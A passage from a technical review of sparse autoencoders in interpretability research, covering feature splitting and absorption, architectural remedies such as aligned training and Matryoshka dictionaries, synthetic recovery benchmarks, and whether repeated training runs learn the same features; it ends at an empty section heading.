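Feature splitting spreads one feature over several atoms. Suppose "mathematics" always occurs with either "algebra" or "geometry", in equal shares, and the three features are perpendicular with strength 1. If the dictionary has only one atom, the best choice has a cosine of 0.82 with "mathematics" and includes some of each subfield. With two atoms, the dictionary can reconstruct everything perfectly by using one for "mathematics plus algebra" and one for "mathematics plus geometry". Each then has a cosine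 of 0.71 with "mathematics", which has no atom of its own.

If "mathematics" also occurs alone, a third atom can represent it exactly, but the L1 penalty is lower if its latent stays off when the input is about algebra or geometry. The same data therefore produce hedging with one atom, splitting with two and absorption with three.

Chanin and colleagues found that an autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B had split the feature for words starting with "L" into separate latents for lowercase and uppercase. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best latent and then added a second. The second latent clearly raised the F1 score for "L" but barely changed it for "N". They don't consider this kind of split much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction may be useful. Absorption is harder to notice because the exceptions look arbitrary.

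Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, present evidence that splitting does not stop at some dictionary size with a complete list of basic features. If it did, it would be harmless for identifiability. They moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a technique called stitching, and found that some represented features the smaller one lacked. They also trained meta-autoencoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on another autoencoder's atoms, and found that latents from large dictionaries often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. In an example from related work by Bussmann and colleagues, an "Einstein" latent separated into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

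So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the larger ones were not made of basic parts. This is good evidence that the dictionary learned by an autoencoder of a given size shouldn't be treated as the final list of a model's features. It is weaker evidence that no such list exists, because absorption predicts the same result: an atom along p + c should break down into p and c even if those are the true features. A meta-autoencoder also has its own size and sparsity settings, so its results depend on the same kinds of choices. Leask and colleagues suggest either trying other methods of finding basic units or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

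### Tied and aligned weights

Each proposed remedy restricts the solutions that training can reach. Tied weights rule out the absorbed solution for a ReLU autoencoder. Latent 1 then has p as both its atom and its detector, so its reading is the same for p + c as for p, and it can't switch off when c is present. Under TopK with k = 1, absorption survives, because latent 2's reading on p + c is 1.41 and latent 1's is 1, so only latent 2 stays active. Tying doesn't address hedging, because a hedged latent's detector and atom already match.

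Using 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, Brzozowski and Chung found that tying reduced the number of dead latents but worsened reconstruction. Tied initialisation, a milder option, only starts the detectors and atoms as copies of each other. It doesn't rule out either fault, because training can then separate them.

Brzozowski and Chung's own method, aligned training, requires only that each latent's detector wᵢ and atom dᵢ satisfy

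wᵢ · dᵢ = 1

To enforce this, they train a free vector vᵢ and add whatever multiple of the atom makes the product equal to 1:

wᵢ = vᵢ + ((1 − vᵢ · dᵢ)/‖dᵢ‖²) dᵢ

The detector can still tilt away from overlapping features. In the first example of overlapping features, the detector (1, −0.75) for d₁ = (1, 0) meets the condition, although it would not be possible with tied weights.

The motivation came from existing autoencoders, where these products cluster near either 1 or 0. In one autoencoder trained on a Pythia model, latents with higher products were more likely to have a close match in a larger autoencoder (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat easier to describe (correlation 0.32). Standard ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents had about 20% dead latents, and aligned training reduced this to almost none. It also improved reconstruction for both models and all three dictionary sizes, and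 made separate runs agree more closely.

Results were less uniform on a test that removes the latents for an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. Aligned training did better at every L0 tested on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B the standard method did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110.

None of this shows that the atoms are closer to the true features. The absorbed solution satisfies the alignment condition exactly, since (p − c) · p = 1 and √2c · (p + c)/√2 = 1. A hedged latent can too. Aligned training seems to be a good way to avoid useless latents, but it doesn't remove the reasons for mixing features.

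### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, targets absorption more directly. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest, then a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary. With x̂ₘ for the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ for their sparsity penalty, the loss is

Σₘ βₘ(‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

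The standard version sets every weight βₘ to 1. If the first group contains only latent 1, switching that latent off for p + c leaves the whole activation unexplained at that level. But a group with one latent is a very narrow dictionary, so its atom tilts towards c. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe the design as reducing absorption but increasing hedging.

Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent's detector and hedging adds some, so one proposal is to adjust the weights until the two faults offset each other. In a synthetic test with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave almost perfect latents, but a single weight can't always balance every feature.

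On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries with five nested groups of 128 to 32,768 latents. Giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than the standard Matryoshka or an ordinary autoencoder on three measures, including classification from a few latents, and still kept absorption low. Higher weights on the small groups did better on the test of removing unwanted cues, and Chanin and colleagues can't fully explain why. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best of the five types tested, despite poor reconstruction.

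### Atoms inside the data's convex hull

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where atoms can lie. Each atom has to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so it stays inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. Using every activation would be too expensive, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means, a standard clustering method. With the centres as the rows of C and the weights as the rows of A, the dictionary, with one atom per row, is

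D = AC + Λ

The correction Λ lets each atom move a short distance outside the hull.

On activations from the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, the relaxed version explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for TopK. The average cosine between matched atoms from separate runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for TopK. Fel and colleagues also made image collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a latent that detected it. The average accuracy was 94% for the relaxed version and 81% for TopK.

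Keeping atoms close to real activations doesn't guarantee that they match the true features. Suppose the data contain only zero, p and p + c, where p is the parent feature and c is the child. No activation contains the child without the parent, so the direction c lies outside the convex hull of the data, while the absorbed atom's direction, p + c, passes through one of the hull's corners. Subtracting the mean first puts the origin inside the hull, which makes a short atom along c possible. Preprocessing therefore affects which features the method can represent.

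### Whether the stability comes from a shared start

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the agreement between runs comes from their initialisation. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, A starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each atom starts at a cluster centre. Runs that share centres therefore begin with identical dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung also started ordinary TopK autoencoders from the cluster centres, to separate the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched atoms from two runs (lower means closer agreement) and the share of variance the autoencoder explains.

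| Method | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

When runs shared a starting point, ordinary TopK runs agreed more closely than archetypal ones and reconstructed better. In another experiment on Pythia-160M, archetypal runs used the same centres but began from different random weights. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from each atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from 0.88 to 0.35, compared with a fall to 0.17 for ordinary TopK runs with random starts.

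Brzozowski and Chung also found that a large mean in the activations distorts the measure, because all the cluster centres then point partly towards the mean and look alike. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between two centres was 0.36 before subtracting the mean and almost zero afterwards. The archetypal paper reports standardising the data, which would remove the mean, but they found no such step in the public code.

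The experiments cover one layer of one language model and images from a single class, rabbits, with no search over settings. Brzozowski and Chung also have a competing method for making runs agree. The central criticism is still convincing, because it follows from the published pseudocode and the comparison isolates the effect of the starting point. A fixed start is a reasonable way to get a reproducible dictionary, but agreement between runs that began with the same atoms is not evidence that the data determine those atoms.

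The criticism doesn't apply to the collage results, which measure detection of known objects. The cluster centres alone don't explain those results, since k-means scored only 77% on the same test. But Fel and colleagues didn't include a TopK autoencoder that started from the centres, so the improvement could come from the starting point, the constraint or both.

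## Recovery tests on data with known features

Because nobody has a list of a language model's true features, direct tests of recovery use synthetic data with planted features.

### How a test works

A typical test has six steps:

1. Draw the true features, usually as random directions of length 1.
2. Draw a sparse code for each activation, which sets the features that are present and how strong they are.
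3. Add up the features at those strengths to get the activation.
4. Train an autoencoder on the activations alone.
5. Pair its atoms with the true features.
6. Score the pairs.

The matched cosine measures whether the atoms point in the right directions. It is an average over matched pairs, as in comparisons of two runs, but each pair here consists of an atom and a true feature. Some researchers instead compare each true feature with its nearest atom, which lets one atom count for several features. With either method, random atoms can score well above zero. With 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the atom nearest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares its similarity scores with those of a random dictionary.

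Precision and recall measure how well a latent detects a feature. Suppose a feature is present in 50 of 1,000 activations, and the latent is active on 60, including 45 of those 50. Precision is 45/60, or 75%, and recall is 45/50, or 90%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here.

Explained variance measures reconstruction. With x̄ for the average activation, it is

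1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average. The formula doesn't involve the true features, so researchers can also use it on language models. Recovery tests can show whether a high score on a language model is evidence of good atoms.

For sparse autoencoders on language models, this kind of test goes back to a 2022 post by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Their data had 512 random features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. A ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the features well across a tenfold range of penalty strengths, as long as it had at least as many latents as features.

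### High explained variance with few features recovered

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) made the test much harder. Its data had 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active independently of the others, and 20 were active at a time on average. The autoencoders had the correct number of latents and average L0. In one version, every feature occurred in 0.6% of activations. In the other, the frequencies had a long tail, from 6% down to about 3 in a million.

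When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When feature frequencies had a long tail, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

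The low percentages partly reflect how the feature frequencies were drawn. In the long-tailed data, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. An autoencoder that learns only the common features can therefore explain much of the data, but it would be of little use for finding a rare concept.

This can't explain the equal-frequency result, but reconstruction is easy with so many atoms in so few dimensions. By a rough calculation, if a dictionary has 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the 20 atoms closest to a vector of pure noise, each at its best strength, would explain about two thirds of the vector's squared length. An explained variance of 67% is therefore no evidence of recovery in this setting.

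TopK found nearly every feature when frequencies were equal, so the data contain enough information to identify them, and the other three types failed for some other reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. This may be right, but BatchTopK's poor result is odd, because the number of active features varied between activations and BatchTopK allows for that. On the less crowded Linear Representation Bench, TopK and BatchTopK recovered almost the same share of features.

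### Autoencoders that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the usual benchmarks for language models would notice a failure of this kind. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines, each with a different random part:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms are random and never change, while training adjusts the encoder. The random draw follows the covariance of real activations, so the atoms favour directions in which activations vary a lot.
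- Frozen encoder: the detectors are random and never change, while training adjusts their thresholds and the atoms.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the atoms start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Training adjusts the encoder freely.

The evaluation used three benchmarks besides explained variance, including interpretability and sparse probing. Interpretability is the auto-interpretability score described earlier, here expressed as an accuracy. Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept, such as the language of a text, on the single most relevant latent. Guessing scores 0.5 on both.

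The RAVEL test measures causal editing. For example, to change the country the model associates with Paris, the test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a learned mask to select which ones. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often other attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 with an L0 of 160.

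| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline matched full training on all three measures. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal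 editing. With only three runs per autoencoder, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

The soft-frozen decoder also lets atoms move away from their random starting directions. Each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. An atom that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, and the closest of 73,728 random atoms could reach about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that almost certainly no atom can turn far enough to match a given feature, but an edit may work with partial alignment. When they raised the required cosine to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68. With fully frozen atoms it was about 0.55, so the learned part of each atom seems to matter.

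We can learn little about causal editing from the other two layers. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51–0.53 and the baselines scored 0.48–0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other attribute intact.

The paper's more modest conclusion, that good scores on these benchmarks don't show that the features are correct, still holds. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder has no learned atoms, yet it scored within 0.03 of a fully trained one on sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

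An earlier baseline randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for autoencoders on random and trained transformers. These scores may therefore partly reflect the text rather than what the model has learned.

### Correlation, hierarchy and superposition together

Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic features were independent. SynthSAEBench, the source of the matching-pursuit results described earlier, adds more of the structure that researchers expect in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build it in three parts:

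- Correlation. For each activation, the generator draws one normally distributed number per feature, with weak correlations between the numbers. A feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common the feature is.
- Hierarchy. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees in which each parent has four children. A child can occur only with its parent, at most one of the four can occur at a time, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's.
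- Superposition. In 768 dimensions, the average feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

About 34 features are active at a time. The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features in the data, because a language model is also assumed to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

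Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka had the best F1, about 0.88, and the best matched cosine. Matching pursuit led only in reconstruction, where it benefits from fitting accidental overlaps between features. JumpReLU and BatchTopK came in between, with nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25. Matryoshka still led in recovery and matching pursuit in reconstruction when the researchers varied the correlations, feature frequencies and hierarchy depth.

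A higher L0 improved recall and lowered precision, as in the first-letter experiments. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained the same five types on these data and plotted both recovery scores against L0. F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25–30 for Matryoshka and fell steadily for the other types, while the matched cosine rose slightly or levelled off. The best L0 for detecting features may therefore be lower than the best L0 for learning atoms to steer with.

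To set a ceiling for detection, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised linear probes on the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974. A probe, like a standard encoder, makes one linear pass and applies a threshold, so the amortisation gap can't explain most of the autoencoders' shortfall here. The features are also exact directions by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain it either. They attribute the shortfall to the architectures and their training. Hedging caused by the small dictionary probably contributes too, but they regard this as part of the problem a better autoencoder should solve.

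The ranking of architectures is less certain than five runs per setting might suggest. Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four types on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka did worst. At k = 20, its average cosine was 0.31, while TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include, scored 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their earlier experiment, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adapted the training of some types, including Matryoshka, to the benchmark. Training differences may therefore matter as much as architecture.

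### Which benchmarks track true recovery

Researchers can't compute a matched cosine for a language model, so they compare autoencoders using indirect benchmarks, many of which are in a suite called SAEBench. Chanin built synthetic versions of three of these benchmarks and checked whether autoencoders that recovered the true features better also scored higher.

One of the three tests is sparse probing, and the other two ablate latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) resembles the earlier test with gender and professions. It trains a classifier on data in which one gender always goes with one profession, ablates the N latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the N latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether the classifiers for other classes are unaffected.

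The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark and the matched cosine across 35 trained autoencoders. A value of 1 means both measures rank the autoencoders in the same order, and −1 means the orders are reversed. All the tasks involve features common enough that the autoencoders should learn them.

| Benchmark (number of latents used) | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
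|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks recovery fairly well, but it can't rank the good autoencoders. Probes using 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for nearly all the autoencoders, even though their matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP is uninformative at its usual setting of 10 latents.

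With 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. The oracle is an artificial autoencoder whose atoms are the 4,096 most frequent true features and whose codes are exact. SCR looks acceptable when only the trained autoencoders are compared. On variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each variant had only five trained autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores often fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

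Chanin also made two controls by damaging a real autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One kept the encoder and shuffled the atoms, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. The other used random weights, with a threshold chosen to keep L0 the same.

| Benchmark | Original | Shuffled atoms | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
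| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the atoms did not change the sparse probing or interpretability scores, because neither metric uses the atoms. Sparse probing scores can still correlate with the matched cosine among ordinary trained autoencoders, presumably because an autoencoder with a better encoder tends to have better atoms too. But a high interpretability score is evidence only that the latent detects the feature in its label, not that its atom points along that feature.

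The RAVEL score fell to 0.29 under both controls, although Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines scored at least 0.55 on the same layer. The difference is probably due to training. In the frozen baselines, the trainable half had adapted to the random half, so the autoencoder could still partly reconstruct activations. In Chanin's controls, the two halves no longer fitted together or had never been trained, so an edit would mostly damage the activation. A benchmark can therefore detect a broken autoencoder and still give a fairly good score to one with random atoms. Chanin cites the frozen-baseline results as evidence of problems with benchmarks.

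### How far the results carry over to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound. They argue that an autoencoder that fails when features are linear by construction has little chance of working on a language model, whose features may not be linear. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that adding realistic correlations to their data would only make recovery harder.

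This is reasonable if the synthetic data are easier than real activations in every way that matters, but they may not be. Their features point in random directions, whereas a trained network might reduce interference by keeping apart features that often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues' data are also unusually crowded. By a common rule of thumb, finding a sparse code takes about k ln(m/k) dimensions when k of m features are active. Their data would need 102 dimensions but have 100, while 4,096 features with 40 active would need 185, far fewer than the 768 in Pythia-160M. Nobody knows how crowded a real model is, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they can't know the right number of features, degree of correlation or depth of hierarchy. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model.

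They point out in their benchmark's favour that it reproduces several patterns seen in language models. Matryoshka autoencoders do well on probing but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on probing, supervised probes beat autoencoders, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision. The agreement is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the benchmark's design, because they included hierarchy and correlation after earlier work had found that both cause problems for autoencoders.

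Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence than failure. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeats the 2022 toy test and notes that the original method worked on simulated data but struggled on real models.

Korznikov and colleagues similarly conclude that TopK's good recovery on synthetic data is an artefact of the simple setup, because its frozen variants again scored close to the fully trained version on Gemma-2-2B. Their evidence doesn't support this conclusion, because similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find the true features if the benchmarks can't measure whether an autoencoder has found them.

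## Whether repeated training finds the same features

The practical test of identifiability on a language model is to train the autoencoder again from a different random start and compare the two dictionaries.

### Counting shared latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights, so both runs saw the same data in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm twice, once to pair atoms between the runs and once to pair detectors. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees.

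By this rule, two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of their latents. For two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, the share was 30%.

The same average cosine can go with very different shares of pairs above a threshold. If six of ten pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the other four 0.3, the average is 0.69 and 60% of pairs exceed 0.7. If all ten have a cosine of 0.69, the average is the same but no pair exceeds 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's data looked more like the first case, with one group of close matches and another of poor ones.

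One-to-one pairing can also lower the count of shared features. Suppose one run has a single atom for words starting with "L" and the other has two, for lowercase and uppercase, each with a cosine of 0.75 to the first run's atom. A nearest-neighbour rule counts both of the second run's atoms as shared, while one-to-one pairing counts only one. This seems to be rare in practice. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matched features with either rule. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a 98% overlap between the sets of features that the two rules matched.

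Dead latents can matter more, because their atoms learn little from the data and so match across runs at cosines near chance, about 0.15 for dictionaries of this size. If a fifth of the latents in each run are dead and the rest match at 0.95, the average is only 0.79. Starting runs from the same weights inflates the average instead, because atoms that hardly move still match. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every autoencoder in that collection started from the same seed. They therefore suspect that earlier reports of matching features across its layers depended partly on the shared start.

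### A much higher figure for TopK

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report agreement of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, also on Pythia-160M. They argue that training can produce consistent features and that researchers should routinely report consistency.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from how matches are measured. The 0.80 is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms, with no threshold or check on the detectors. Of the pairs that Song and colleagues sorted by cosine, 83% had a cosine above 0.58, and the rest were poor matches.

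Song and colleagues also used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, who found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows. Song and colleagues trained on the activation that passes between layers, whereas Paulo and Belrose used the output of one component inside a layer. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave each method its highest agreement, so their 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what an ordinary run would give. Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, and longer training raises agreement, so training length doesn't explain the gap.

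The two papers also rank the methods differently. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across training runs than TopK ones on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent. Their ReLU autoencoders had many latents that were almost never active, which lowered their average. Gerasimov and colleagues, who used an extra loss to revive dead latents, also found ReLU more stable, so the treatment of dead latents may explain part of the difference in rankings.

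Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem that a dictionary's spark must exceed 2k if decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result always returns the original code. They argue that TopK training pushes autoencoders towards this exact recovery. But the rank argument behind the amortisation gap shows that no one-pass encoder can achieve it when there are more latents than dimensions and k is at least 2. The theorem therefore can't explain why overcomplete TopK autoencoders agree across training runs.

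Their synthetic tests are more useful because they show how dictionary size affects agreement between runs. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the average cosine was 0.95 between true features and their matched atoms but 0.77 between runs. The runs had recovered the features well, but their spare latents differed. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Random atoms would score about 0.67 in the 20 dimensions they used, so 0.75 is only about 0.08 above chance.

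Song and colleagues conclude that agreement between runs is a practical lower bound on recovery. The bound held in these tests, but it fails for features that always occur together, because every run merges them.

### Which latents come back

With nine runs instead of two, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some latents must be much more likely to reappear than others.

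Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all runs or very few.

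How often a latent activates partly explains whether it is stable. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an average matched cosine of 0.51 for their rarest latents and 0.96 for their most frequent.

Stable and unstable latents also tend to activate on different kinds of text. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mention spelling patterns, such as words starting with "Tor". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% of those for stable latents. One stable latent activates on the phrase "so as to" and similar constructions.

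Removing unstable latents did little damage. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, more than enough to offset the difference in frequency, reconstruction and next-word prediction suffered much less than when they removed the stable ones. Researchers who study only the latents that affect the model most will therefore find less instability than the raw count suggests.

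The choice of activation function changed the result considerably:

| Method | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

At similar sparsity, ReLU is more stable than TopK but reconstructs worse. It can nearly match the reconstruction of TopK with k = 32 and remain more stable, but it needs almost three times as many active latents.

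Longer training reduced the unstable share for TopK until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share from 8% to 5% at layer 7 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of these latents were stable across runs, although some still had convincing descriptions. Agreement between runs can therefore reveal a difference between trained and random models that interpretability scores don't show.

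### The same subspace in another basis

An unstable atom may be missing from the next run, or the next run may cover the same part of activation space with different atoms. Suppose several features lie in one plane. Any two non-parallel atoms in that plane can reconstruct every point in it, provided their latents can be negative or the dictionary also contains their opposites. Two runs could therefore learn different atoms that span the same plane.

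Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found similar subspaces.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable atoms of one run and found the directions along which they vary most. These directions described the unstable atoms of another run almost as well as that run's own directions did. A classifier that separated unstable atoms from the rest in one run worked nearly as well on other runs, with an F1 of around 0.7.

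So the unstable atoms come from a reproducible but large region. Its effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors substantially uses, was about 450–500 of GPT-2's 768, compared with about 620 for stable atoms. A region of this size constrains an individual atom much less than a plane does. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises from a choice of basis.

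In the synthetic data, the individual features in the plane were also partly recoverable. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations with exactly one unstable latent active and added that latent's contribution to the reconstruction error. The sum was approximately the true feature that the latent was standing in for. Clustering these sums gave atoms that matched the true features much better. The method relied on knowing how many features to look for, but it shows that the data contained information ordinary training had not used.

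### Stable atoms with different codes

Two runs can also agree on every atom and still use them differently, which is why the definition of statistical identifiability that Nelson and colleagues give has separate conditions for codes and atoms. For encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′ from two runs on unlimited data, one reordering Π, with sign flips, must satisfy

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every activation x

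‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

If the activations are bounded, almost any method would satisfy the definition for large enough ε₁ and ε₂, so the definition is informative only when they are small.

Their impossibility theorem shows that the second condition doesn't imply the first. The proof adds two atoms to a plane that two others already span. For k = 2, the four atoms can be

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

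The activation (1, 1) can then be coded as (1, 1, 0, 0) or as (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75). Both codes reconstruct it exactly with two latents. One encoder could always use the first pair of latents and another the second, with the same dictionary and the same reconstruction error.

The theorem establishes only that such dictionaries exist. The one in the proof is extreme because all its atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so with k = 40 it could reconstruct only 40 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions. Experiments are needed to determine whether learned dictionaries have milder versions of the same problem.

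### Approximate restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property would exclude this example. Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version that applies only to the union of the supports of any two activations in the data.

To measure how close a set S of atoms comes to this, they use the eigenvalues λᵢ of the table of inner products between the atoms:

R(S) = average of (λᵢ − 1)²

For perpendicular atoms of length 1, every eigenvalue is 1 and R is zero. For two atoms with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so R is c². To reduce computation, R is evaluated on the 2k latents with the largest readings for a single activation. R can also serve as a training penalty.

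For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, R is about 0.10, which matches their results on random synthetic features. On Pythia-160M, R was 0.183 for the dictionaries of ordinary TopK autoencoders. The penalty reduced R from 0.183 to 0.114 for a related design. But R is an average, while the theorem depends on the worst direction. For the same 80 random atoms, the restricted isometry constant δ is about 0.75, not far below the theorem's limit of 1.

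### When two runs must nearly agree

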